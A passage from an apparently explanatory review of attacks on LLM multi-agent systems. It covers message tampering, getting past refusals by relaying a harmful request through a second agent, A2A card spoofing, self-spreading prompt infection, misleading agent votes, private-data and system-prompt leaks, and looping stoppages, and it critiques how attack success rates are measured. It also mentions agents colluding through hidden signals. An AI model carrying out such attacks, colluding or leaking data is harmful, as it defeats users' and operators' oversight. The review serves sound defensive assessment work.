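The chain was by far the easiest place to plant a wrong answer, probably because its agents pass messages on without discussing them. Discussion helped far less against the attacker's other two goals. The researchers suggest that agents accept an extra function more easily because it does not interfere with the task.

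These results do not isolate the effect of topology, because the designs also differ in the number of agents, from three to six, and in whether the agents or a separate judge give the final answer. The victim's position may also matter more than the shape of the network. In the complete network, tampering with messages to the third speaker instead of the second raised the success rate for wrong biology answers from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the chain's rate. The Camel results also contain a mistake, since one table gives 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the complete network, while two others give the reverse. The later position paper by He and colleagues summarises the study as showing that trees and random links are more robust, but these figures do not support a conclusion that strong.

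The researchers also attacked two systems that imitate software companies. In MetaGPT, a chain with no correction step, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when it targeted the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of attempts when it targeted the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, so agents outside the coding phase have little opportunity to introduce code.

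A fixed format might also help explain why text added to the banking planner's message so rarely succeeded. But the banking experiment used newer models and ready-made injection templates, whereas He and colleagues used an attacker that adapted to the conversation. Persuasiveness clearly mattered in their study, where the least persuasive version of the attacker produced wrong biology answers in AutoGen only 14% to 20% of the time. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so a bank should not conclude that its internal messages are safe.

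### Requests from another agent

An attacker may not need to tamper with anything in transit if an agent acts because another agent asked it to. *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to deliver a request to install harmful software. A person made the request directly, a document in the agent's knowledge base contained it, or one agent read the document and passed the request to another agent with command-line access.

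The figures changed a great deal between versions of the paper. The table shows the share of models that the researchers classed as vulnerable.

| Route | Earlier version, 17 models | Latest version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

The agent route ranks first in both versions, but its lead over a direct request has shrunk from 41 points to under 6, so citing the earlier figures would overstate the difference.

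The latest version tried six prompts on each model, with up to three runs of each, and classed a model as vulnerable if even one run succeeded. This makes the percentages look worse than a typical attempt would be. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 18 runs would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

A model that refused nine times out of ten would therefore probably count as vulnerable. The success rates for the best prompt on each route are more informative, and they still differ considerably, at 77.8% through a document and 100% through another agent.

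Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because only three models resisted the document and only one of those also resisted the person. The receiving agent was also given a different role, which was solely to carry out what the calling agent sent and return the result. It may have complied because of those role instructions rather than because the sender was an AI. A better test would keep the role and the request the same and change only the apparent sender.

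Dividing the work between two agents seems to have stopped those three models from refusing. Each declined to act on the document when it had the necessary tool itself. In the two-agent version, the model that read the document passed the request on, and a second copy of the same model carried it out without seeing the document. Passing on a request may look less harmful than carrying it out, though the researchers did not test this.

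Delegation can remove harmful instructions if the receiving agent can do only one narrow task. The researchers gave three models a tool meant only for checking network connections. The attack still succeeded when it came through a person or a document, but it failed when it came through another agent, because the receiving agent extracted the network address and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the attack succeeded through the other agent as well.

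The researchers deliberately used simple system prompts to measure how the models behave with little guidance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and neither DTap nor Malla and Siby repeated the three-way comparison, so it remains unclear whether newer models still treat a request from another agent differently.

### Agents reached through A2A

A2A extends all these routes to agents that the developer does not control. Google contributed the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and version 1.0.0 of the specification followed in 2026, according to *We Have All the Cards* (2026). An agent chooses another by reading its agent card, then sends it a task. The task moves through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and the result comes back as an artifact, such as a document. Nobody on the sending side can inspect the remote agent's model, memory or tools.

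Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested six weaknesses in this process.

| Weakness | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agent card spoofing | A fake card diverts tasks to the attacker's agent |
| Capability cloaking | An agent can do things that its card leaves out |
| Cycle overflow | Subtasks wait for one another in a circle and never finish |
| Half-open task flooding | Tasks that wait for missing input use up the system's capacity |
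| Agent-side request forgery | A link makes an agent fetch private material with its own privileges |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | A returned document runs a script in the user's browser |

In the researchers' tests on official A2A demonstrations for travel, healthcare and finance, several of the attacks succeeded every time. Request forgery and script injection are old problems in web security, so an assessor can look for them with established methods. Half-open flooding lets a customer cause a stoppage, a route missing from Yang and colleagues' typical attack paths.

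Some of the measurements are easy to misread. In the spoofing test, an agent had to pick the genuine card from a set with ten fakes. An agent choosing at random would be wrong 10 times out of 11, so a 91% attack success rate would show only that the agent could not tell the cards apart. For cloaking, Li and colleagues measured how much worse the system did on ordinary tasks, so a hidden function that copied customers' data without disrupting their tasks would score close to zero.

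Demonstrations also tend to lack the protections of a commercial product, and these demonstrations probably predate version 1.0.0. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) describes the A2ASecBench tasks as short, with few steps, and offers a longer benchmark that traces an exploit to its effect on the finished task. Spoofing may still be a problem in current systems, since *AgentRFC* found in March 2026 that signing agent cards was still optional.

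### How a request loses its origin and limits

Most of these attacks are possible because, as a request passes from one agent to another, the system keeps the instruction but loses who gave it, why, and how far their permission extended. Yang and colleagues observe that each exchange can be valid on its own while the whole run is unsafe, because a summary, a translation or a handover has dropped something a later decision needed. Malla and Siby give the example of an agent that sees only part of a task and so can't check whether a web address is the one the user asked for.

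Computer scientists have known a version of this problem since 1988 as the confused deputy, in which a program with authority misuses it on behalf of somebody who lacks it. This might happen in the banking assistant if a bill contained a false account number.

| Step | What arrives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks the planner to pay a bill | A request from a known customer | Nothing |
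| The executor opens the bill and reports back | A result from the executor | A clear sign that an outsider wrote the text |
| The planner sends a revised plan | An instruction from the planner | The fact that the account number came from the bill |
| The executor calls the payment tool | An account number and an amount | The customer's purpose and spending limit |

The executor is the deputy in this example, because it has the authority to pay.

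An assessor can work out how much authority is at stake. Let $\mathrm{Can}(i)$ be the set of actions that agent $i$ can take itself, and $D(i)$ the agents to which it can pass work, directly or through others. If those agents act on whatever they receive, someone who controls what agent $i$ passes on can reach

$$R(i) = \mathrm{Can}(i) \cup \bigcup_{j \in D(i)} \mathrm{Can}(j).$$

Let $L$ be the set of actions that the customer authorised for this task. The worrying actions are those in $R(i)$ but not in $L$. For the planner, $\mathrm{Can}(i)$ contains only reading the account, but $R(i)$ includes every payment the executor can make, and $L$ contains a single payment to a saved payee. $R(i)$ is a worst case, because agents refuse some requests and narrow tools block others.

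A single agent can also confuse an attacker's text with its user's request, but it usually still has the original text in its context, so a more capable model might notice the difference. In a multi-agent system, the executor may receive only the account number. A more capable model would not help much there, because the message lacks the information needed to tell the two apart.

A digital signature would stop the tampering that He and colleagues studied, but it would not help if, for example, the plan already contained the wrong account number for a payment. The system would also need to record where each important value came from, and the receiving agent or tool would have to use that record. The legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* show how a crude record could fail. The agents found a planted directive in a case file, where they would expect genuine ones, so the label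 "from the case file" would have been accurate but would not have helped them recognize the directive as planted.

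## Spread between agents, group decisions, leaks and stoppages

An attacker can redirect a tool call by getting just one agent to obey the wrong instruction. Other failures involve several agents. Harmful text can copy itself from agent to agent, a vote can go wrong even when every voter is honest, private details can leak through messages that no user sees, and the agents can stop working. Researchers have studied these failures unevenly. In their table of the main evidence for each attack path, Yang and colleagues cite 11 works on spread, 13 on manipulated decisions, 11 on leaks and one on stoppages.

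### Spread

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. Every agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text, and kept an album of images from recent chats. In each round, half of the agents picked an image from their album and asked a partner about it, and the partner stored a copy. The researchers put one altered image into one agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were producing harmful questions and answers, although the researchers did nothing further.

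The researchers describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of disease. Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks a question, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

The first term counts new carriers. It contains a 2 because a carrier asks the question in only half of its chats. The second term counts recoveries. If $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma$, the share of carriers settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, and otherwise the image dies out. With $\beta = 0.8$, three-quarters of the agents end up carrying the image if $\gamma = 0.1$, and none do if $\gamma = 0.4$.

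Agents in this simulation recovered by forgetting. Each agent's album dropped its oldest image when full, so agents with longer memories took longer to recover. Giving agents more memory to make them more useful may therefore also make infections last longer.

Agent Smith shows how fast harmful material can spread under favourable conditions. The agents all ran on one model, so an image that misled one would probably mislead the rest, and any agent could meet any other. The formula also assumes a very large group, so it is of little use for a system with only a planner and an executor.

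In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed a similar effect with text. Their malicious prompts copied themselves from one agent to the next even when the agents did not share all their messages, so restricting who sees which message was not enough on its own. The researchers' defence, LLM Tagging, substantially reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards.

Both studies used models that are now old. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports more recent tests, from 2026, of 14 attack routes on a system of six agents. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time overall, and 4.2% of the time once the system had four architectural defences. This suggests that text can still cross between agents, but these rates don't show how many agents each injection reached.

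### What remains after the source is gone

Later research pays more attention to what agents store. *AgentWorm* follows an attack through messages, stored state and later actions, and *When Child Inherits* covers inherited memory and authority. Yang and colleagues cite both as emerging evidence.

Removing the source of an influence may not remove its effect. For example, the text of the bill stayed in the banking assistant's record after the customer deleted the bill. The influence may also take forms other than a stored copy.

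| What remains | Why deleting the bill does not help |
|---|---|
| A stored copy | The record of earlier steps still contains the text |
| A summary or plan | The planner's notes contain the false account number but not the name of the bill, so a search for the bill misses them |
| Another agent's memory | A helper that started with a copy of the planner's memory keeps its own copy |
| Delegated authority | A permission that one agent passed to another stays valid until someone revokes it |
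| A completed action | The money has already left the account |

In Agent Smith's model, if every question passes the image on and no agent forgets it, the number of carriers grows by about half in each early round. After ten rounds, one carrier has become about $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. Removing the original agent then leaves about 57 others, any of which can continue the spread.

An attack can spread through shared memory without this chain of contacts, since one entry can reach every agent that reads it. If an operator clears each agent's own context but leaves the shared entry in place, the agents may pick it up again on their next task. Recovery therefore requires tracing the copies as well as blocking the attacker. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread.

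Stored text almost certainly outlasts its source. It is less certain how often an agent will act on an old entry, which probably depends on how the system retrieves memories and how the entry is worded. An assessor can measure this for a particular system by deleting the source partway through a test and then giving the agents several ordinary tasks.

### Group decisions

Designers often have several agents answer the same question in the hope that their errors will cancel out. This works only to the extent that the errors are independent.

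Take a yes-or-no question with no reason to favour either answer at the start, and five agents that are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the odds that they are right are

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^5 = 1{,}024 \text{ to } 1.$$

Suppose instead that the five agents run on the same model, read the same document and always make the same mistakes. Their agreement is then no stronger evidence than one agent's answer, and the odds are only 4 to 1. Real groups fall somewhere between these two cases, and a vote count does not show where. Agents may also coordinate secretly by hiding signals in ordinary-looking messages, which also makes their agreement weak evidence.

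*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of agents that shared a source, using tweets about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. A team of attacking agents selected and arranged true tweets to suggest a false claim, and fake accounts posted them. Five agents acting as neutral analysts read the same feed, drew their own conclusions, and then said whether they believed the false claim.

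In one example, the posts led an analyst to conclude that a police officer was the first person killed in the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, when the attackers had already killed journalists inside the building. No single post stated the false claim, so a fact-checker looking at one post at a time would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers tested 14 models from four families, though their abstract says 14 families. The share of analysts that accepted the false claim ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers then tried to catch the mistake with either a majority vote among the five analysts or an AI judge that saw both the feed and the analysts' reports. Both methods accepted the false claim well over half the time, though the judge did slightly better.

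This is to be expected when the voting agents have all read the same misleading material. Voting can even make a group more likely than a single agent to accept a false claim. If each of five analysts has an independent 70% chance of accepting the claim, the chance that at least three accept it is about 84%. Adding analysts would raise that figure further. Giving them different sources would probably help more.

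Hu and colleagues also conclude that stronger reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but their results support this only for small open models. At 7 billion parameters, for example, DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted the false claim 79.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% for an ordinary Qwen model. Among commercial models, the rate instead fell from 85.5% for GPT-4.1-nano to 65.9% for the larger GPT-4.1. Newer models may therefore do considerably better than these averages suggest.

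The study has other limits. The final question named the false claim, which may have prompted some analysts to agree with it. The simulated feed also lacked the objections that real users might have posted. When the researchers replaced the team of attackers with a single agent, the success rate fell from 77.0% to 26.8%. This shows that teamwork helped the attackers, but not that a group of analysts is easier to mislead than one.

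Some agents in a group may be malicious rather than mistaken, and may tell different agents different things. The classical guarantee that the honest agents will still reach the same decision holds only if fewer than a third of the agents are faulty. A group of seven can therefore tolerate at most two faulty agents.

With two faulty agents out of seven, the honest ones cannot wait for more than five confirmations, because the faulty two may never reply. Any two sets of five agents share at least $5 + 5 - 7 = 3$ members. At most two of those are faulty, so at least one honest agent belongs to both sets, and it will not confirm two conflicting decisions.

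If three of seven agents are faulty, the honest ones can wait for only four confirmations. Two sets of four may share only $4 + 4 - 7 = 1$ agent. If that agent is faulty, it can confirm "pay" to one set and "do not pay" to the other.

A simple vote is easier to protect if a trusted program collects exactly one vote from each agent. Four honest agents can then outvote three malicious ones, but only if all four are right.

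The condition is easy to misuse with language models. It guarantees that honest agents agree, not that they are correct, so seven honest agents misled by the same feed may all agree on a wrong answer. $f$ must also include agents that fail together. If three of the seven run on the same model, one text that misleads the model can make $f$ equal to three, even if no attacker has taken over any of them.

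Ko and colleagues argue, without measurements, that voting is especially fragile when the agents belong to different organisations, because colluding agents may outvote an honest minority. Each organisation also keeps its own logs, so it may be unable to tell that two apparently separate reports have the same origin.

### Leaks

A system can return a harmless answer even after its agents have passed a customer's entire file between them. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each typically containing 29 private fields, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The task required only about three of these fields.

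The researchers ran the scenarios on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with a single agent doing all the work and with a coordinator passing work to a second agent. They counted a leak if any unneeded field appeared in the final answer, a message between agents or shared memory.

| Where an unneeded field appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
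| Messages between agents | Does not apply | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Does not apply | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Two agents therefore revealed less to the user than one did, but exposed more inside the system. In 41.7% of all runs, an internal channel leaked but the final answer did not. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that a check of final answers would miss, but that share is about 61%, because only 68.9% of runs leaked at all (41.7 divided by 68.9).

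Most of this exposure did not come from attacks. The agents apparently shared too much because nothing stopped them. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attacker, 70.6% with a weak attacker and 66.3% with a strong one. The paper says elsewhere that adding attacks raised the rate from around 30% to 68.8%, but the lower figure comes from a separate, smaller test. It also reports an "attack success rate" of 79.9%, which does not measure the effect of the attacks because so many fields leak without them.

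Whether this counts as a security failure depends on who can read the messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues count every unneeded field as a leak, even when both agents belong to the same organisation. That is a reasonable privacy standard, because several laws require organisations to limit internal sharing to what is necessary, but it is much stricter than asking whether an outsider obtained the data. If the bank controls both agents and their logs, a balance in the planner's message would not break the promise to keep balances from everyone except the customer. The same message would break that promise if another company ran the executor.

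Agents leaked information through messages in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 96.2% with Mistral Large. All five models leaked more through messages than through final answers. That pattern may be more reliable than the exact rates, because the models are old and the researchers tested only pairs of agents.

Checks on internal messages need to catch paraphrases as well as exact details such as account numbers. Of 226 leaks classified by type, 184 paraphrased the private information, for example by saying that a balance was above a certain amount. A filter on final answers does not stop internal leaks because it does not check the messages between agents. In one test, such a filter reduced leaks in the answer from 48% to 1%, while internal leaks stayed at 31%. In a separate test of 120 scenarios, filtering the internal channels as well reduced internal leaks from 31.5%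 to 2.4%, but task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Some tasks probably needed the information that the filter removed.

A system may also disclose its own design. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested an attack called MASLeak, in which an ordinary user tries to learn the agents' instructions, their tools and how they are connected. The user sees only what the last agent returns. For the attack to work, a request must reach the right agent, that agent must disclose something, and the disclosure must survive every later agent. The chance of success is therefore a product:

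$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{disclose}) \times P(\text{survive}).$$

If each of these three steps has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the attack succeeds about 73% of the time. Information is more likely to get lost in a longer chain of agents. In the experiments, the success rate of extraction fell as teams grew from three agents to six, but it stayed fairly high.

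The researchers built 810 synthetic applications in software, finance and medicine and ran them on four models. These are the ranges of the average results for each model.

| What the attacker tried to learn | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | Accuracy score (F1) of 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Connections between agents | Similarity of 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Exact system prompts | 52% to 72% |
| Exact task instructions | 60% to 80% |
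| Tools | 35% to 71% |

The abstract gives higher figures of 87% for prompts and task instructions and 92% for the system's architecture. A topology similarity of 0.9 means that the attacker's maps were close to the real ones on average, not that 90% of the maps were right.

Having several agents did defeat older extraction methods adapted from attacks on single models, none of which recovered an exact system prompt. But MASLeak typically needed fewer than ten queries, so hiding the internal messages does little to protect the design. These results support the assumption in the bank's threat model that the biller knows how the assistant works. A competitor could use the leaked design to copy the product, and an attacker who knows the agents' roles can aim later attacks more precisely.

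### Stoppages

Agents can also stop one another from working. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in which an agent keeps repeating a useless task and tells its neighbours to do the same. Each affected agent wastes computing resources instead of doing useful work. The instruction can look harmless, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may have no reason to refuse it.

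The researchers tested groups of three, five and ten agents in the AutoGen and Camel frameworks, with four models and ten trials for each combination. When every agent could read the shared conversation, the average share of agents that the attack blocked ranged from 22% to 100%. In a further test with five topologies, it ranged from 57% to 98%. The star was the most vulnerable topology for three of the four models, probably because its central agent communicates with all the others.

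CORBA did better than a simpler attack in all five topologies, but not in every small group. With five GPT-3.5-turbo agents in AutoGen, CORBA blocked 22% of the agents and the simpler attack blocked 74%. Ten trials are too few for precise estimates. The four models tested (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are also well behind those of late 2026.

The measure also doesn't show how many customers would lose service. Zhou and colleagues counted blocked agents in groups that could talk freely. A limit on the number of messages per task might stop the repetition quickly. If the bank started a fresh pair of agents for each customer, a blocked pair would delay only one payment. The attack would break the bank's promise to other customers only if their sessions shared something it could exhaust, such as an agent, a message queue or a computing budget.

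CORBA is the only study that Yang and colleagues list as direct evidence for attacks on shared resources. Two studies from the previous section add a little evidence. A2ASecBench tested unfinished tasks that fill up a system's capacity, and Malla and Siby produced delegation loops. None of the three studies shows how a large commercial service would cope with a sustained attack.

There is even less evidence about attacks on the components that supervise the agents. Yang and colleagues point out that central control gives a better view of the system but makes a failure of the controller more damaging. For example, if every payment has to pass through one checking agent, an attacker who blocks that agent can stop all payments. An assessor should therefore find out what the system does when the checking agent does not respond, since letting payments through unchecked leaves it open to fraud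 and holding them gives an attacker a way to stop the service.

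## Running tests and reading attack success rates

After listing the ways a system could fail, an assessor has to find out which of them actually happen. Assessors usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of counted attempts in which the attacker reached a defined goal. Two teams can test the same system honestly and report very different rates because they tried different attacks, counted different things as attempts, or had different standards for success.

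### Benchmarks, red teams and competitions

A fixed benchmark is a published set of tasks and attacks that anyone can run. In adaptive red teaming, testers design attacks for one system and improve them based on the results. In a public competition, an organiser lets many outsiders attack a test version of the system and pays for attacks that work.

Of these, a benchmark usually takes the fewest resources. An assessor can repeat it exactly, so it is good for comparing systems and for checking that an old weakness has not returned after a change. But real attackers aren't limited to the attacks in the benchmark, and the developer may have trained the model to resist exactly those.

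*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much attack success rates can rise when testers design attacks for a specific model. CAISI tested an agent on AgentDojo, the benchmark that includes the simulated bank. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting injected instructions. In the office-work tasks, the strongest of the benchmark's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model using a random subset of those tasks, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other environments, including the bank, although the testers had developed them only on office work.

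The 11% accurately measured how well the old attacks worked, but it was a poor guide to the agent's safety. An assessor who gets a low rate on a benchmark should still have someone try to design new attacks.

A competition brings in many more people with different ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the AI-security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Of all the attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at times, with attack success rates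 from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The ranking of the models is less reliable than one from a controlled test. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack (the models had false names), and a few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others had it on.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, but the true limit may be higher because the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners. Participants did have unusual advantages, since they saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. An expert with the same advantages might succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time.

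The organisers repeat the competition with new scenarios and models because published attacks go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026.

CAISI and Gray Swan tested single agents. Their lessons about method also apply to multi-agent systems, but their attack success rates do not show how often the same attacks would get past a planner and an executor. A bank might start with a benchmark, which will reveal easily found problems and confirm that the test setup works, and then have a red team play the attackers in its threat model. A competition on its own assistant would cost more and require a convincing copy of the system without real customers' data. The bank can still use published results from other competitions when it chooses a model.

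### What the multi-agent benchmarks contain

Three benchmarks are designed for multi-agent systems. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of four agents, such as a legal team with a researcher, an analyst, a drafter and a compliance checker. PEAR (Dong and colleagues) tests systems that pair a planner with an executor. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests six existing systems in which an attacker has influenced one agent, its inputs or its messages.

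| | TAMAS | PEAR | ACIArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 100 in education, law, finance, healthcare and news | 84 in banking, travel, office work and Slack | Hard problems in mathematics, coding, science and medicine |
| Attacks | 300 cases of six types | 120 harmful requests, and 1,680 pairings of an ordinary task with an injection | 1,356 cases based on 28 attacks |
| Systems | Several arrangements in AutoGen and CrewAI | One planner and one executor | Six, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and CAMEL |
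| Models attacked | Ten, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B |

In TAMAS, the most effective attacks came through the user's request. Direct injections succeeded 82% of the time on average when an orchestrator ran the AutoGen team. When the agents chose who acted next, requests that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority also succeeded 82% of the time. Indirect injections succeeded less often, at 27% with the orchestrator and 56% when the agents took turns in a fixed order.

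Kavathekar and colleagues gave the agents special attack tools and, for these three types of attack, counted an attack as successful when an agent used one of those tools. This makes scoring easy, but a real newsroom would not give its agents a tool for falsifying the news they gather. Each published percentage for a model is also based on only 50 cases, so a single case changes it by two percentage points.

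In one of PEAR's two tests, the user directly asks for something harmful. The system complied with 81% to 93% of requests for harmful actions and 69% to 81% of requests that would expose private data. However, an honest customer might make some of these requests. In one "harmful" task, the user asks the assistant to change the account's password and the name on it, and in one privacy task, the user asks for a full summary of their own account. An assistant that refused would be annoying to use, and a bank would normally address the danger by checking who had logged in.

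PEAR's injection test is more relevant to the biller, because the customer's request is harmless and the attacker adds text to it or to the agents' messages. With GPT models, injections aimed at harmful actions succeeded 61% of the time when the text reached the executor along with the plan, 76% when it was in the executor's report, and 82% when it reached the planner along with the task. With Gemini models, the success rates ranged from 78% to 89%, and the highest was also for text that reached the planner with the task.

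Dong and colleagues also conclude that pairs of models that are better at ordinary tasks are easier to attack. This is plausible, since both traits may depend on following instructions well, but the evidence is weak. They attacked only three pairs from each model family. In their main example, one pair completed about 72% of ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded for 82.5% of harmful requests. The other pair completed about 70%, and attacks succeeded for 81%. The margins of error are as large as these differences.

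An and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered each attack, tried the variants on several systems, and kept those that a language model rated as both harmful and hard to notice. Coding was the most vulnerable field. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks that tried to make the system carry out an unintended action succeeded in every coding case with MetaGPT and with a debate system, in 81% of cases with AutoGen, and in 20% with CAMEL. An and colleagues suggest that instructions are easy to hide in code because it is long and structured, and small changes can alter what it does.

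The models tested in all three benchmarks are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the published rates may not apply to a new system. The tasks and attacks are still useful because an assessor can rerun them on the models they intend to deploy. For the banking assistant, PEAR is the obvious benchmark to start with, since it has the same design and some of the same tasks.

### The banking experiment in detail

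He and colleagues tested the banking assistant with injection templates adapted from PEAR. The planner ran on GPT-5-mini, and the executor ran on either GPT-5-mini or the smaller GPT-5-nano. These are the complete results.

| Attacker's goal | Point of injection | Success, GPT-5-mini | Utility, GPT-5-mini | Success, GPT-5-nano | Utility, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Planner's start | 87.1% | 84.3% | 92.1% | 80.7% |
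| Private data | Executor's start | 11.4% | 86.4% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Private data | Executor's end | 95.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% | 81.4% |
| Harmful action | Planner's start | 87.1% | 84.3% | 92.1% | 80.7% |
| Harmful action | Executor's start | 0.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Harmful action | Executor's end | 95.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% | 81.4% |

Only at the executor's start did the attacks usually fail. Before using these numbers, an assessor should check what they can support.

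Five of the six pairs of success and utility figures are the same for both goals, probably because of a copying error. It is safest to treat the matching rows as one set of measurements for an unknown goal. He and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses are "largely goal-agnostic", but this conclusion relies on the matching rows, so the experiment gives it little support.

He et al. also conclude that the weaknesses come from interactions within the system rather than from individual agents or models. The experiment cannot show this, because it has no single-agent baseline. The results do suggest that this pair is easy to mislead at two of the three points tested.

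The low rates at the executor's start also need careful interpretation, because in PEAR, injections at the same point succeeded 53% to 61% of the time with GPT models. Both sets of results could be right, since PEAR's figures are averages over four environments. If the success rate in the banking environment were 0%, the other three would need to average about 81% to produce 61% overall, which is possible. But small differences in the templates might also explain the gap.

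The experiment doesn't quite match the bank's threat model either. An attacker at the planner's start adds text to the customer's task, which a biller cannot do. An attack at the executor's end is closer to the bank's case, because the executor's report may include text from the bill. But the testers added the injection directly to the report instead of putting it in a file for the executor to open. The 96% is a good reason to test a malicious bill early, but it does not predict the result of that test. A better test would change only the bill, not the request or messages, and check the account afterwards.

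### What counts as an attempt, and as a success

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations. Thirteen calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events over different sets of attempts. A rate of 60% in one may therefore mean something quite different from 60% in another, so it makes little sense to rank or average the rates.

The Gray Swan competition shows how much the denominator matters. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. The same 8,648 successes therefore give two rates:

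$$\frac{8{,}648}{271{,}588} \approx 3.2\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8{,}648}{67{,}634} \approx 12.8\%.$$

Dziemian and colleagues report success per attempt, which makes sense for a question about attackers who keep trying. Dividing by submissions instead would make the models look four times as vulnerable on the same results.

The definition of success can matter even more. In the TAMAS attacks by colluding agents, two agents each have a harmful tool, and the attack counts as successful only if both use their tools. When GPT-4o agents took turns, both used their tools in 6% of cases, and at least one did in 48%. When Gemini 2.0 Flash agents chose who acted next, the corresponding rates were 0% and 28%. A 0% score would be misleading if either action alone would do serious damage.

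Yang and colleagues recommend stating what each rate is measured over, such as runs, agents or messages, and defining the event that counts as a successful attack. For the banking assistant, "the share of runs with a payment to a payee the customer had not saved" is a much better label than "attack success rate".

An average over several goals can also hide the most important result. CAISI's testers tried five attack tasks, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, another was to run a malicious program, and a third was to steal and delete the user's largest files and then demand a ransom. A bank would care far more about a 10% success rate for the ransom task than a 90% rate for the email, so it should look at each task separately.

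A defence can also lower the success rate of attacks with one goal and raise it for attacks with another. When An and colleagues repeated the user's request to the agents in MetaGPT as a defence, the success rate of attacks that redirected its coding work fell from 79% to 10%, but the rate for attacks that extracted information rose from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues think the second rate rose because those attacks hide their goal inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforces both.

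### Where the attack stopped, and why

A single success rate does not show how close the failed attacks came to succeeding. Suppose the bank tests two designs with the same malicious bill, 100 times each, and gets the results below, which are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Runs in design A | Runs in design B |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the malicious text | 100 | 100 |
| The planner puts the false account number in the plan | 5 | 90 |
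| The executor tries to pay it | 5 | 90 |
| The payment goes through | 5 | 5 |

Attacks succeed 5% of the time against both designs. But in design B, the agents follow the malicious bill's instructions almost every time, and a check at the payment tool stops most of the harm. That may be acceptable if the check is reliable, but the bank needs to know that it is relying on the check. Otherwise, somebody might relax the check later, believing that the agents are good at spotting malicious bills.

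An and colleagues try to capture part of this with a "propagation vulnerability index". They make one agent malicious at a time and record the success rate for each. They then take an average that gives more weight to agents farther from the final answer:

$$PVI = \sum_i \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}\, ASR_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the shortest distance from agent $i$ to the final answer and $ASR_i$ is the success rate when that agent is malicious. Take a chain of three agents at distances 3, 2 and 1, with success rates of 30%, 60% and 90%. The index is

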